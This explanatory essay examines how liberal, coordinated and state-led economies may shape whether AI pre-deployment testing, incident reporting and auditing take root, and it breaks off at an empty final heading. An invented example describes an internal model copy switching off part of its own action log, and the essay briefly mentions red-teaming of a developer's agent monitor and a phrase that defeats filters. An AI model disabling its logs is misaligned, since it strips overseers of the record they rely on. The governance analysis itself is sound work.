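# How national institutions shape which AI safety practices take root

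## The three safety practices and the question about countries

AI safety practices are the routines that AI developers and outsiders use to look for dangers in AI systems and act on what they find. Company policies and new laws rely heavily on three of them. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its release. Incident reporting means telling a regulator, an industry body or the public about harms and near misses. Third-party auditing means having an outside body check a developer's systems or safety practices. Most debate about all three concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

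Aircraft makers, drug companies and boiler owners have worked under versions of these three practices for generations, and those versions spread unevenly across countries. Comparative political economy, the study of how countries' economic and political institutions differ and the effects of those differences, offers one explanation. That explanation may or may not hold for AI.

### One release, three practices

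An invented company, Calder, plans to launch a model called Calder 3. Six weeks before launch, it gives a government testing institute a version without safeguards to test what the model can do. The testers find that it can carry out most of a break-in to a company network without human help. Calder strengthens its filters and launches the model. So far, this example involves only pre-deployment evaluation.

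Two months later an agent (a version of Calder 3 that takes actions on a computer by itself) deletes a clinic's appointment records, and patients miss treatment. Calder files a report with the regulator. In the same week one of Calder's engineers notices that a copy of the model used inside the company has switched off part of the log of its actions. The engineer restores the log before any damage occurs. Whether anyone outside Calder hears of this near miss depends on how the law defines an incident and whether the engineer expects thanks or trouble for writing it down.

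At the end of the year, an audit firm checks whether Calder has followed its published safety policy, in which it promises that a person will read every serious alert from the monitoring system within a day. The auditors draw 200 alerts from the records and find that 31 went unread for longer than that. They don't need to question the model to discover this. Calder's board receives their full findings, and the public receives a shortened version.

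### Testing before release

Developers test their own models, and some also let outsiders test them, including private evaluators, such as the American nonprofit METR, and government institutes, of which the British and American ones are the best known. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which outside testers send tasks to the model through an external interface and do not see the company's internal systems. In May 2026 NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave the institute versions with reduced safeguards or none, as in the Calder example.

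The developer sees the results, governments see some of them, and the public sees less. Britain's AI Security Institute withholds some of its findings because they often contain sensitive material. Taxpayers fund this testing, and the institute reports a budget of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. Private evaluators are in a weaker position because they depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

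A developer has to do very little after a bad test result. The British institute is not a regulator and does not label systems "safe" or "unsafe", as techUK (2024), a trade association, explained to its members. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements". Still, Brundage and colleagues report that British and American testers found problems that developers then fixed before release. A developer can also decline to hand over its model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the British institute would not get the two companies' new models to test.

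Pre-deployment evaluation by outsiders therefore requires skilled testers, computing power, some assurance of access, and tests that measure what the assessors want to measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it still is to build such tests.

### Reporting what went wrong

The company that built or runs the system usually has to report incidents, though users, researchers and journalists can too. What has to be reported depends on how the law defines an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that European law defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened, while California's definition also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer but has not yet hurt anyone. Calder's lost appointment records might count under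 the European definition if the harm to patients was serious. The disabled log probably would not, but it might count under California's if the deception raised the risk of catastrophe enough.

Incident reports go to a regulator, sometimes to other agencies, and sometimes to the public through an open database. The reporter spends staff time and takes a legal risk, and the authority has to read what comes in. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider duty to report adds to the burden on both. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), most incident reporting currently relies on voluntary initiatives.

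An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, so what matters is whether the recipient investigates, warns other companies, changes the rules, or does nothing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers one way to judge this. Its checklist for a country's reporting system covers an official channel, a legal duty, near misses, arrangements for passing information on, and published official records of how authorities handled specific incidents. The published records are much harder to produce without a working system than the other items, which a government can satisfy largely on paper.

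The outside support that incident reporting needs most is legal protection for the person who reports, because an engineer who writes down a near miss may be supplying evidence against a colleague or an employer. Aviation has long dealt with this problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the American system, in which NASA collects confidential reports on behalf of the aviation regulator, so pilots report to a different agency from the one that can punish them. The European Union's aviation rules, which *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) holds up as a model, combine a duty to report with non-punitive treatment and the removal of names. AI has few such protections. Sidhu and colleagues know of no widely used near-miss system for AI, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 prominent forms for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that only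 three let the reporter stay anonymous.

Incident reporting is closely related to vulnerability disclosure. For example, an outside researcher might discover a phrase that defeats Calder 3's filters and write to Calder so that the company can fix the weakness before someone exploits it. No incident has happened yet. Longpre and colleagues define a vulnerability as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and an incident as a real event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that the American cybersecurity agency CISA runs a separate channel for each. Near misses belong with incidents because something did occur, even though it hurt nobody.

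### Audit, evaluation and inspection

People often use "evaluation" and "audit" interchangeably. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) deliberately puts evaluations, inspections and monitoring all under "audit". The narrower usage of Brundage and colleagues is more helpful for a question about national institutions. In their terms, an evaluation measures or describes the properties of a model, system or organisation. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party that assures others that a company's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. An audit can therefore use evaluations as evidence, but it also needs a claim or standard to check against. A developer can evaluate its own model but cannot, by definition, carry out a third-party audit of itself.

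Some outside work is clearly evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes assessors whom developers bring in for specialist knowledge or as extra staff during busy periods of testing, with little emphasis on checking the developer's claims. Other work falls between evaluation and audit. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic, a frontier developer, uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. This was testing, but it was closer to an audit because it examined the company's own safeguards. Charnock and colleagues call it an embedded assessment and count it as the first of its kind at a frontier developer.

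For full audits, Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight. Boards and executives would read the complete report, as would regulators in some cases, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. The difficulty is how to pay the auditors. In financial auditing the audited company pays, and Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an AI auditor would find it hard to avoid that dependence.

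Charnock and colleagues want a bad audit finding to go to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board if the problem is serious or unresolved, and eventually to a government body if other mechanisms fail. If no regulator, customer, insurer or court cares about the finding, it may go no further than the senior employee.

Audits mainly need two things from outside: a market of competent auditors and someone to accredit them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described AI assurance, the wider trade of checking AI systems, as fragmented and largely ad hoc. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, by their full definition, did not yet exist. Illinois has since passed a law that requires a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, so demand for auditors is arriving ahead of supply.

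Government inspectors enter by legal right and can often start penalty proceedings, whereas third-party auditors usually enter under a contract and issue an opinion. Stein and colleagues studied nine high-risk industries and found that the division of work between governments and private auditors varies. For civil aircraft, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the checks and in collecting and judging the evidence. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only judges the auditors.

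### Why the country might matter

All three practices rely on something the developer cannot supply alone. A promise to protect reporters does little unless courts or regulators uphold it. An audit means more where there is an accepted standard and someone refuses to deal with companies that fail it. Government testers need a ministry to fund them, and without a law requiring access they depend on the developer's goodwill. Courts, trade associations and ministries exist nearly everywhere, but their powers and habits differ by country, so a company may find that the same practice works in one country and fades in another.

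Three types of economy help sort these differences. In a liberal market economy, such as the United States or Britain, firms deal with others mainly through markets, contracts and courts. In a coordinated market economy, such as Germany or Japan, firms rely heavily on associations, long-term ties and negotiated standards. In a state-led economy, such as China, the state steers firms through ownership, finance, licences or direct instruction.

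American customers and insurers might demand Calder's audit, a German industry association might write the standard for it, and a Chinese ministry might make it a condition of a licence. These are guesses from the definitions. The general claim behind them, the fit argument, is that a safety practice lasts where existing national institutions supply what it needs. A practice has taken root only when firms have adopted it, actually carry it out, and keep it up after the first pressure has gone.

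Little published work directly applies this idea to AI safety practices. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) reviews studies of national AI strategies, including one by Hine and Floridi that relates American and Chinese policy to each country's values and political institutions. But a strategy is a statement of intent, and a country can have one without any working audits.

Stein and colleagues drew their cases mostly from the United States and compared each with its counterpart in the European Union and Britain. They found no major differences, though American rules were slightly more liberal in most of the industries. Perhaps a technology's danger and secrecy determine who checks it, whatever the country. But the comparison was brief, covered how regimes are designed and not how well they work, and left out Japan and China.

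### Why earlier regimes serve as evidence

The direct way to test the fit argument would be to watch the three AI practices for 20 years in a dozen countries, which nobody can do yet. The AI Security Institute began building its testing team in November 2023 and describes model evaluation as a new and rapidly evolving science. Some arrangements are also not public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the US government had still not released the voluntary testing framework it completed in August. The record is too short to show whether a practice has taken root or depends on current attention.

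Older regimes have existed long enough to show the difference institutions make. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States made drug approval before sale mandatory after a form of sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, and that the thalidomide tragedy of 1957–1961 led to stricter requirements. American aviation certification began in 1926 and tightened after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956. Such records cover quiet decades as well as scandals, and other countries dealt with similar products under different institutions. Drug and vehicle approval are the closest analogues to pre-deployment evaluation. Quality certification resembles third-party audit, aviation reporting is the obvious precedent for incident reporting, and boiler inspection falls between audit and state inspection.

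The comparison is limited because developers change their models constantly, while a boiler stays much the same between inspections. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Older regimes are therefore better evidence about who will pay for checks and whether people will report honestly than about how often checks need repeating.

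## Liberal, coordinated and state-led economies

Political economists have sorted capitalist countries into types since at least the 1960s, and for a long time they looked mainly at governments and trade unions. Hall and Soskice's *Varieties of Capitalism* (2001) focuses on companies instead. It argues that a company needs cooperation from workers, lenders, suppliers and sometimes rivals, who may each have reasons to withhold it, and that countries differ in how companies usually get that cooperation. The distinction between liberal and coordinated market economies comes from this book. The state-led type comes from other writers, who disagree about what it means.

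### Five problems every company faces

The book's opening chapter, *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism*, names five areas in which companies need others to cooperate. Its main examples are Germany for coordinated economies and the United States for liberal ones.

| Area | The company's problem | Usual answer in Germany | Usual answer in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial relations | Agreeing on pay and conditions | Unions and employers' associations bargain industry by industry | Employers mostly deal with individual workers |
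| Training | Getting skilled staff without losing them to rivals | Associations supervise apprenticeships | Schools and universities teach general skills |
| Corporate governance | Raising money from investors who want assurance | Investors learn about the company through business networks and can wait for returns | Investors rely on published accounts and the share price |
| Relations between firms | Sharing technology and agreeing on standards | Joint research, with standards from industry associations | Licensing, takeovers, hiring from rivals, and races to set the standard |
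| Employees | Getting staff to share what they know | Elected works councils have a say over layoffs and conditions | Managers can hire and fire freely |

National institutions affect whether companies train their workers. An apprenticeship costs money, and a rival that trains nobody can offer the finished apprentice a higher wage. If every company expects this, few will train. German employers' associations press large companies to take apprentices and check that they do, while industry-wide pay deals limit how much more a rival can offer. American companies have no comparable body, so they leave most early training to schools and universities, and workers sensibly choose skills they can use at any company.

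The German solution depends on organisations that can pass on information, watch their members and punish cheats. Hall and Soskice add a fourth ability, deliberation, or bringing the parties together to discuss a problem and reach an agreement. It matters because many problems have several workable solutions that share out the gains differently, and the parties have to settle on one. Formal rules are not enough, because companies also need a sense, built up over years, of what the others will do. This is one reason a government cannot simply copy another country's associations.

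The same reasoning applies to a company's dealings with government. A ministry that wants to raise technical standards in an industry needs private information from companies, which fear that the ministry will later use it against them. Drawing on research by the political scientist Stewart Wood, Hall and Soskice argue that a strong association can act as an intermediary. Companies confide in it because it answers to them, and the ministry deals with one body instead of hundreds. Wood concluded that several British schemes to reorganise industry failed because power was so concentrated in the cabinet that companies could not trust its promises. Safety regulators also depend on companies' private information, so this part of the theory is more directly relevant to the fit argument than the parts about pay and skills.

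### Why institutions come in sets

Two institutions are complementary when having one raises the return from the other. The standard example is long-term employment combined with patient finance, meaning money from investors who do not react to every bad quarter.

Weller, a hypothetical machine-maker, can either promise its workers long-term jobs or hire and fire as it needs. It can raise money either from patient investors or from the stock market. The figures below, also hypothetical, give its profit over ten years in millions of euros.

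| | Long-term jobs | Hire and fire |
|---|---|---|
| Patient finance | 15 | 11 |
| Stock-market finance | 9 | 15 |

With patient finance, promising long-term jobs adds 4 million (15 minus 11), because workers who expect to stay will learn the quirks of Weller's own machines. With stock-market finance, the same promise costs 6 million (9 minus 15), because in the first recession the share price falls, investors demand cuts, and Weller lays off the people it has just paid to train. Complementarity means that the value of the promise depends on the source of the money.

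Suppose Weller starts with long-term jobs and patient finance, and a reform moves it to stock-market finance but leaves its promises to workers in place. Profit drops from 15 to 9, and recovers only if Weller abandons the promises too. A half-finished reform can therefore be worse than either complete arrangement, so people with a stake in the old arrangement have good reason to defend it.

Hall and Soskice offer some evidence that companies in different countries respond differently to the same pressure. They cite Michael Knetter's study of what exporters did when their home currency rose and made their goods more expensive abroad. British companies tended to pass the increase on to customers and protect their profits, while German companies held their prices, accepted lower returns and kept their market share. A British company risks a takeover if its profits fall and can easily cut staff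 if sales drop, whereas a German company has more patient investors and cannot quickly cut staff.

Neither type of economy performs better overall. Between 1985 and 1998, the liberal economies in Hall and Soskice's data grew faster on average than the coordinated ones (3.2 per cent a year against 2.3) but had higher unemployment (8.9 per cent against 6.1). Hall and Soskice also don't expect every institution in a country to match, because different arrangements can sometimes do the same job and some institutions survive from the past without having been chosen for their efficiency.

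### Measuring coordination

Hall and Gingerich (2009), in *Varieties of Capitalism and Institutional Complementarities in the Political Economy*, tried to measure the difference between the types in 20 rich countries, using data mostly from 1990 to 1995. No direct measure of coordination exists for that many countries, so they used six indicators that they expected to go with it. Three concern finance: how far the law protects ordinary shareholders, how many large companies lack a controlling shareholder, and how big the stock market is relative to the economy. The other three concern labour: the level at which unions and employers coordinate pay, how closely they do so, and the share of workers who have been in their jobs for less than a year.

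Hall and Gingerich then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether assumed hidden quantities can explain how the visible measures vary together. They assumed two, coordination in finance and coordination in labour relations, each affecting only its own three measures. All six measures were related to them in the expected direction. The two quantities had a correlation of 0.81 when scored in the same direction, so countries with coordinated finance generally had coordinated labour relations too. The scores run from 0 for the most market-based country in the sample to 1 for the most coordinated.

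| Country | Labour relations | Corporate governance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Britain | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Ireland | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Switzerland | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Sweden | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| France | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Italy | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Germany | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Japan | 0.94 | 0.72 |

The six English-speaking countries sit together at the market end, and most of northern Europe sits towards the other, much as Hall and Soskice had said. This is decent support, though a good statistical fit is not a demanding test with only 20 countries. Some of the placings are odd. Hall and Gingerich attribute Switzerland's middling score to measurement error, because its large stock market hides many small cross-holdings between companies. Italy scores higher than Japan or Sweden on finance, probably because the finance measures mostly record the absence of a stock-market culture, so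 a country where families control the large companies will score high whether or not those companies cooperate.

The index has a bigger gap when applied to safety practices, because none of its six measures covers regulators, courts or the bodies that write technical standards. It also has no scores for China or South Korea.

### Who writes the standards

An auditor needs a standard to audit against, so how countries write technical standards is more relevant to AI safety than how they bargain over pay. Jay Tate's chapter in *Varieties of Capitalism* compares five countries up to about 2000. Tate finds that companies in liberal economies generally treat a standard as something to sell or use against competitors, while companies in coordinated economies treat it as shared infrastructure.

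In Germany, companies write standards together through industry associations and a private national body, DIN. Tate describes how German companies repeatedly united to defend this system against outsiders, including wartime procurement offices and Social Democrats who wanted more public control. In 1975 the federal government recognised DIN as the national standards body by contract, without passing a law to govern it. The government promised to refer to DIN standards in law and to follow them in its own purchasing.

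The national standards institute in the United States, ANSI, accredits other standards organisations but writes no standards itself. In 1995, half of the country's 400 or so standards organisations did not have its accreditation. American competition law made cooperation between rivals risky, so companies merged or wrote standards internally. They also preferred to certify their own products. From the 1990s, looser competition policy led to many private consortia, often run by a few large companies.

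Britain had the oldest and best-funded national standards body, BSI, yet produced about 40 per cent fewer standards than Germany. British companies could easily ignore BSI. Its great success was a general standard for managing quality. Certification shows that a company follows consistent procedures, but it is little evidence of how good its products are. Even in this liberal economy, the standard relied on the state, because it grew out of military standards and the government subsidised certification for small companies.

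Tate attributes much of the difference to law. German and Japanese codes specify in advance what counts as negligence, so companies can roughly predict their liability when they work together. British and American judges develop the rules case by case, which makes liability harder to predict and gives companies reason to avoid anything that might later look like collusion. Political history matters too, because countries that set up their standards bodies under illiberal governments, or after serious challenges to business, tended to develop coordinated economies and keep them. If Tate is right, a country's type depends partly on its legal and political history, and a new safety institution will have to work within the limits these set.

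### What "state-led" can mean

Hall and Soskice left six countries in an ambiguous position: France, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece and Turkey. They thought these might form a "Mediterranean" type with a history of heavy state intervention. Others have gone further and treated state-led economies as a separate type.

Vivien Schmidt examined France in *The Futures of European Capitalism* (2002). Crouch's *Models of Capitalism* (2005) summarises her three types as market capitalism, managed capitalism (in which the state encourages companies to cooperate) and state capitalism (in which it intervenes directly). Schmidt accepted that the French state had pulled back a long way by 2002, but French companies still worked within habits that it had formed.

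*State-permeated Capitalism in Large Emerging Economies* (Andreas Nölke, Tobias ten Brink and colleagues, 2019) examines Brazil, China, India and South Africa and finds less top-down command than the word "state-led" suggests. Officials and the owners or managers of large domestic companies depend on each other through long-standing and often personal ties. The companies get credit, protection and favourable rules, and the officials get growth and political support. Local governments and rival parts of the state may pursue conflicting goals.

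With Latin America mainly in mind, Schneider (2007), in *Comparing Capitalisms*, sorted economies by how people divide the gains from working together. They do this through markets in liberal economies, negotiation in coordinated ones, trust in "network" economies such as Japan, and orders in "hierarchical" ones. Private owners give most of the orders in a hierarchical economy. Families control large business groups, foreign multinationals run their subsidiaries from abroad, and employers decide alone who gets training. Schneider deliberately took the company's point of view and set aside cases in which politics overwhelms the private sector.

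These writers disagree about who leads the economy. For Schmidt it is a capable central state, for Nölke and colleagues a web of officials and companies, and for Schneider the head of a family firm. In a state like the one Schmidt describes, a ministry can tell a developer to submit to testing. In the state-permeated economy of Nölke and colleagues, the same instruction may end in a bargain, especially if the developer matters to a city's growth. In Schneider's hierarchical economy, compliance may depend on whether the controlling family takes an interest. China, the case that matters most for AI, fits the account by Nölke and colleagues best, and people who see it as a simple chain of command are likely to overestimate how evenly companies carry out an order. Tate, however, counted China, with Japan, among Asia's coordinated economies.

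Researchers have since added other types. Bailey (2024), in *The comparative political economy of sustainability transitions*, mentions "dependent" and "patrimonial" economies, along with a rival school that sorts countries by the source of the demand behind their growth. Types could be added indefinitely, so a new one is worth including only if it leads us to expect something different. For safety practices, the state-led type clearly does, because the state can license, finance or instruct developers.

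### Regulators, lawyers and courts

While these typologies all start with companies and owners, a separate line of research starts with the people who enforce rules, and the distinctions it draws do not match the typologies' categories.

David Vogel's *National Styles of Regulation* (1986) compared environmental policy in Britain and the United States. British inspectors negotiated with companies, rarely prosecuted and left much to the company's judgement. American agencies wrote detailed rules and enforced them through formal proceedings, and companies often fought back in court. Vogel concluded that the two countries had nevertheless made roughly similar progress against pollution. Both are liberal market economies, with the two lowest scores on Hall and Gingerich's index. How a country's companies raise money and hire staff is therefore a poor guide to how its inspectors behave.

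Robert Kagan's *Adversarial Legalism* (2001) takes its title from his term for the American style of making and enforcing policy through litigation driven largely by lawyers rather than by judges or officials. Kagan contrasted this with systems in which officials apply formal rules from above, or in which the parties settle matters informally. He argued that Americans want government to protect them from harm but distrust concentrated power, so they divide authority among many bodies and let private parties sue. This gives outsiders a way to challenge a powerful company, but it is slow, expensive and hard to predict, and it gives companies a reason to be careful about what they write down.

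That last effect will matter for incident reporting. It also complicates the idea of a liberal economy, because American companies face a light market regime and a heavy legal one at the same time. Britain combined similar markets with a much gentler legal style, at least in the period Vogel studied. British regulation has become more formal since, so the contrast is probably weaker now.

### Japan, South Korea and France

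Hall and Soskice classify Japan as a coordinated economy, Schneider as a network economy, and David Coates, whose scheme Schneider reports, as a state-led economy. They disagree because they look at different features of the economy. Japanese companies cooperate mainly within a keiretsu, a family of linked companies from different industries, and compete hard with rivals in their own industry. Hall and Soskice point out that the industry ministry, MITI, had very limited success in getting rivals to do research together, which counts against calling Japan state-led. Tate's evidence is more mixed. The national standards committee was a section of MITI, and retired MITI officials filled senior posts in the industry associations, but the companies themselves started most of the standards work. Japan can fairly be described as a coordinated economy in which the state plays a part.

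South Korea is harder to classify. Hall and Soskice mention it alongside Japan, Hall and Gingerich call it coordinated without giving it a score, and Coates puts it with the state-led economies. Coates's label suits the 1960s and 1970s, when the government controlled the banks and steered loans to chosen business groups. Those groups, the chaebol, remained under family control, which looks hierarchical by Schneider's criteria, although Schneider also notes that foreign multinationals have had an unusually small presence in the country. The best classification depends on the decade. For a current safety practice, one would want to know what a ministry can still require of the chaebol, and the older classifications don't cover that.

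The index's six measures leave out the role of the state. France scores 0.60 and 0.82, close to Sweden, which would make it an ordinary coordinated economy. But many heads of large French companies went through the same elite schools and the civil service, so they have close ties to officials and weak ones to the rest of their own companies. Tate calls France a "mediated" economy, where companies often accept a third party with state backing instead of either competing freely or organising themselves. During the German occupation the Vichy government put standards under a state commissioner, and this arrangement lasted until 1984, when the state gave up most of its supervision. In 1992, however, the state had to offer companies a tax break to get more of them to take part in standards work.

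France also shows the limits of a strong state. Hall and Soskice, relying on work by Pepper Culpepper, report that French governments struggled to build training schemes like Germany's because France lacked strong business associations to monitor companies. A government can require a practice and encourage the organisations that make companies take it seriously, but it cannot create those organisations.

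### Rules from above and below the nation

The types describe national economies, but much of the law that governs AI is not made at the national level. The European Union's AI Act applies the same text in Germany (coordinated), Ireland (liberal) and France (whose type is ambiguous), although national authorities enforce much of it.

It seems a mistake to treat the EU as a fourth kind of economy, since it has no single system of finance, training or pay. Hall and Soskice see it as a place where governments defend the institutions that their own companies rely on. This helps explain why the EU has often told countries to recognise one another's rules instead of imposing one rule on all. Tate found that German companies successfully pressed for a new European approach to technical standards by 1985, and that Germany went on to host more technical committees than any other country. The European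 system came to resemble the German one, although British companies could still ignore many of the resulting standards.

The same rule can also have different effects in different countries. Gunther Teubner's chapter in *Varieties of Capitalism* examines a European directive that brought the continental principle of good faith into British contract law. Teubner calls such an import an irritant. It sets off changes in the legal system that receives it and in the business practices tied to that system, and these changes rarely lead to convergence. If that holds for AI, an identical duty to report incidents could work quite differently in Ireland and Germany.

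In the United States, California's incident rules and Illinois's audit law are binding, while federal testing rests on voluntary agreements. Kagan's work helps explain why even the purest liberal economy might have a statutory audit, since divided authority gives campaigners many places to seek a law. The American model was also never entirely national, because states have long chartered companies and regulated insurers. The country remains a liberal economy under these state laws, as developers still raise money and hire staff in the same way. A liberal economy can therefore produce a legal mandate without any change in how its companies coordinate, so the lack of a federal law is weak evidence about which safety practices will take root.

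### Three objections

Many critics say the theory is static, because if institutions reinforce each other, it is hard to see how any country changes. *Institutional complementarities in the dynamic comparative analysis of capitalism* quotes the political scientist Chris Howell, who described complementary institutions as an interlocking set "that is resistant to change". Crouch agrees that fixed types leave no room for a country to change its character, and prefers to ask which forms of capitalism a country contains, in what proportions, and how the mixture shifts.

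Hall and Soskice reply that they expect institutions to evolve. They argue that the shared expectations behind institutions need constant renewal, and that companies and governments adjust when conditions change. This is reasonable, but it explains how institutions survive better than how new ones form, which is a weakness here because AI safety practices are new almost everywhere. It is safer to treat countries as mixtures of the types, as Crouch does. The index scores from the early 1990s are more useful for roughly ordering countries than for describing any country today.

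The second objection is that industries within a country differ. Crouch's best example is American defence, where the government works closely and secretly with a group of contractors. That sector has driven much American innovation in aerospace and computing, and it does not work like a free market. Hall and Soskice accept that regions and sectors add variation of their own, and their types can be read as describing only what is typical. Read that way, the types don't help much with frontier AI, which is a small and untypical industry with obvious military uses. A government institute that tests models for national security risks may owe more to the defence tradition than to the features of a liberal market economy.

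The third objection concerns the evidence for Hall and Soskice's prediction that liberal economies would excel at radical innovation, such as wholly new products, and coordinated ones at steady improvement. They relied mainly on a comparison of American and German patents in 30 classes of technology for 1983–84 and 1993–94. The two countries had nearly opposite strengths, with the United States stronger in fields such as biotechnology and semiconductors, and Germany in machine tools and transport.

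Mark Zachary Taylor (2004), in *Empirical Evidence Against Varieties of Capitalism's Theory of Technological Innovation*, tested the prediction on a wider set of countries and found that the data did not support it. The apparent pattern depended heavily on including the United States. Crouch adds that the patent comparison classifies whole industries as radical or incremental, so a minor update to Windows would count as radical and a hydrogen car engine as incremental. Finland and Sweden, both coordinated economies, were also leaders in the new telecommunications technology of the time.

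Taylor's result weakens the claim about innovation more than the claims about associations, trust and private information, which rest on other evidence. But it also shows the risk of generalizing from a small sample dominated by one large country. Most frontier developers are American and most of the rest are Chinese, so an apparent contrast between liberal and state-led safety practice could easily reflect only differences between those two countries.

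## The argument that institutions decide which practices take root

The fit argument has four steps:

1. Each practice needs certain supports from outside the company, such as competent auditors for hire or legal protection for people who report near misses.
2. Countries differ in which supports they have, and these differences last for decades.
3. Companies keep up the practices that are cheap for them, given the supports around them.
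4. So the same practice will last in some types of economy and fade in others.

"Cheap" covers staff time, legal risk and what a company loses by going without the practice, as well as the direct bill. Suppose an audit costs Calder, the invented developer, €3 million a year. If its insurer cuts the premiums of audited companies by €4 million each, Calder saves money by continuing the audits. If no insurer, customer or regulator reacts to the audit, Calder gets only what its own managers learn for its €3 million, and may well stop once the newspapers lose interest.

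The steps adapt Hall and Soskice's reasoning about training and finance. No published work seems to set them out for AI safety practices.

### Doubts about each step

The legal historian Alan Watson challenged the first step of this argument with a great deal of evidence that rules pass easily between societies with very different economies. Lawyers argue from authority, so they would rather borrow a respected foreign rule than invent one. If Watson is right, an audit requirement can move to a new society with little more than a lawyer willing to copy it. Teubner (1998), in *Legal Irritants*, accepts much of this history but points out that William Ewald's work on the American Revolution roughly confirms Watson's view for private law and contradicts it for public law, which includes most safety regulation.

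Teubner also adapts a distinction from the lawyer Otto Kahn-Freund. Some rules have few links to life outside the courts and transfer fairly well between countries. Others depend on how an industry or a government works, and copying the text achieves little unless that changes too. Japan could probably adopt a legal definition of an AI incident from California without much trouble. Confidential reporting of near misses would be harder to adopt, because it depends on whether engineers trust their employer and the authority that receives the report.

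One objection to step 2 is that governments can create a missing support. Illinois created demand for AI auditors with one statute, and Britain built a testing institute in about three years. *Changes in varieties of capitalism within the OECD between 2010 and 2020* (2025) reports Vivien Schmidt's 2005 complaint that Hall and Soskice's approach obscures the state's role in coordinating the economy. Teubner, drawing on Soskice, writes in a footnote that politicians can fairly easily turn an economy that coordinates through associations into one that relies on markets, by dismantling the associations, but that the reverse is far slower and harder. This partly answers the objection, because a government can pass a budget or statute within a year or two but cannot build the habit of confiding in an industry association that quickly. Step 2 is therefore more convincing for incident reporting,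 which relies on trust, than for government testing, which relies mostly on money and law.

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue instead that organisations adopt many routines because having them looks responsible, whether or not they help with the work. A company may commission economic forecasts that nobody reads or believes, because forecasts reassure investors and excuse managers when a plan fails. Unenforced "No Smoking" signs still protect a company from charges of negligence. So a company may keep up an expensive practice that does nothing for its work.

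It seems better to narrow step 3. If looking responsible counts as a benefit like any other, the step means only that companies keep what they find worth keeping, which is true of any practice. Wanting to look responsible gives a company a reason to put up a no-smoking sign, but not to enforce it. Companies will also do the work behind a practice if outsiders can tell whether they are doing it and care about the answer.

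One problem for step 4 is that many comparative lawyers believe countries with the same problem find different rules that do the same job. Germany might get audits through a trade association and the United States through insurers, and the audits could be equally good. Teubner doubts that countries do have the same problems. He argues that British companies run on steep hierarchies and German ones on trust, and that each arrangement carries its own risks. His point is persuasive for contract law but less so for AI, because a model that can break into company networks is about equally dangerous everywhere. The fit argument may therefore predict the form a practice takes better than whether it exists.

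The other problem, probably the weakest point in the argument, is that the first three steps only show that practices will last better in some countries than in others. A conclusion about types of economy also requires the relevant supports to vary by type. Britain and the United States are both liberal economies, yet their inspectors and courts have behaved very differently.

### Adopted, carried out, kept up

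A practice takes root in three stages. A company or country *adopts* it when a law, policy or certificate states that it will happen. People *carry it out* when they do the work and the results can change a decision, for example by delaying a release. They *keep it up* when the work continues after the initial pressure, such as a scandal, a new law or a minister's concern, has gone. The text of a law is enough to show adoption. Showing that people carry out the practice requires records such as audit findings and the changes that followed them. Showing that they keep it up requires the same records from several years later, including years with little pressure.

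Meyer and Rowan explain why the first stage is such a poor guide to the second. General rules from outside rarely fit an organisation's particular work. Managers who enforced such rules strictly would mainly produce a public record of their own failures, so they keep the formal structure, let staff work informally, and inspect lightly. This is decoupling, which means adopting a practice on paper while daily work continues unchanged. Meyer and Rowan observe that boards, accrediting agencies and government departments often help by accepting credentials at face value, because checking is more trouble and might undermine an organisation they support.

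As a result, organisations in the same industry can have the same formal practices but differ widely in what they do. Suppose that all ten developers in one country have an audit certificate but only two fix the problems auditors find, while in another country four of the ten have certificates and all four fix the problems. Counting certificates would put the first country far ahead, although twice as many developers in the second fix what auditors find.

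Decoupling need not involve fraud or make a company unsafe. Meyer and Rowan think committed staff often make things work in ways the formal rules do not describe. A developer with a worthless audit, for example, could still have careful engineers.

Some practices are easier to decouple than others. Meyer and Rowan contrast cars, which customers and governments can inspect one by one, with high school graduates, whose education is much harder to discredit. By the same logic, a test of a model should be fairly hard to fake if a second team can repeat it. An audit of a company's internal procedures is easier to turn into a formality. Near-miss reporting is probably the easiest, because outsiders don't know how many near misses there were.

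### Studies that apply the types to AI

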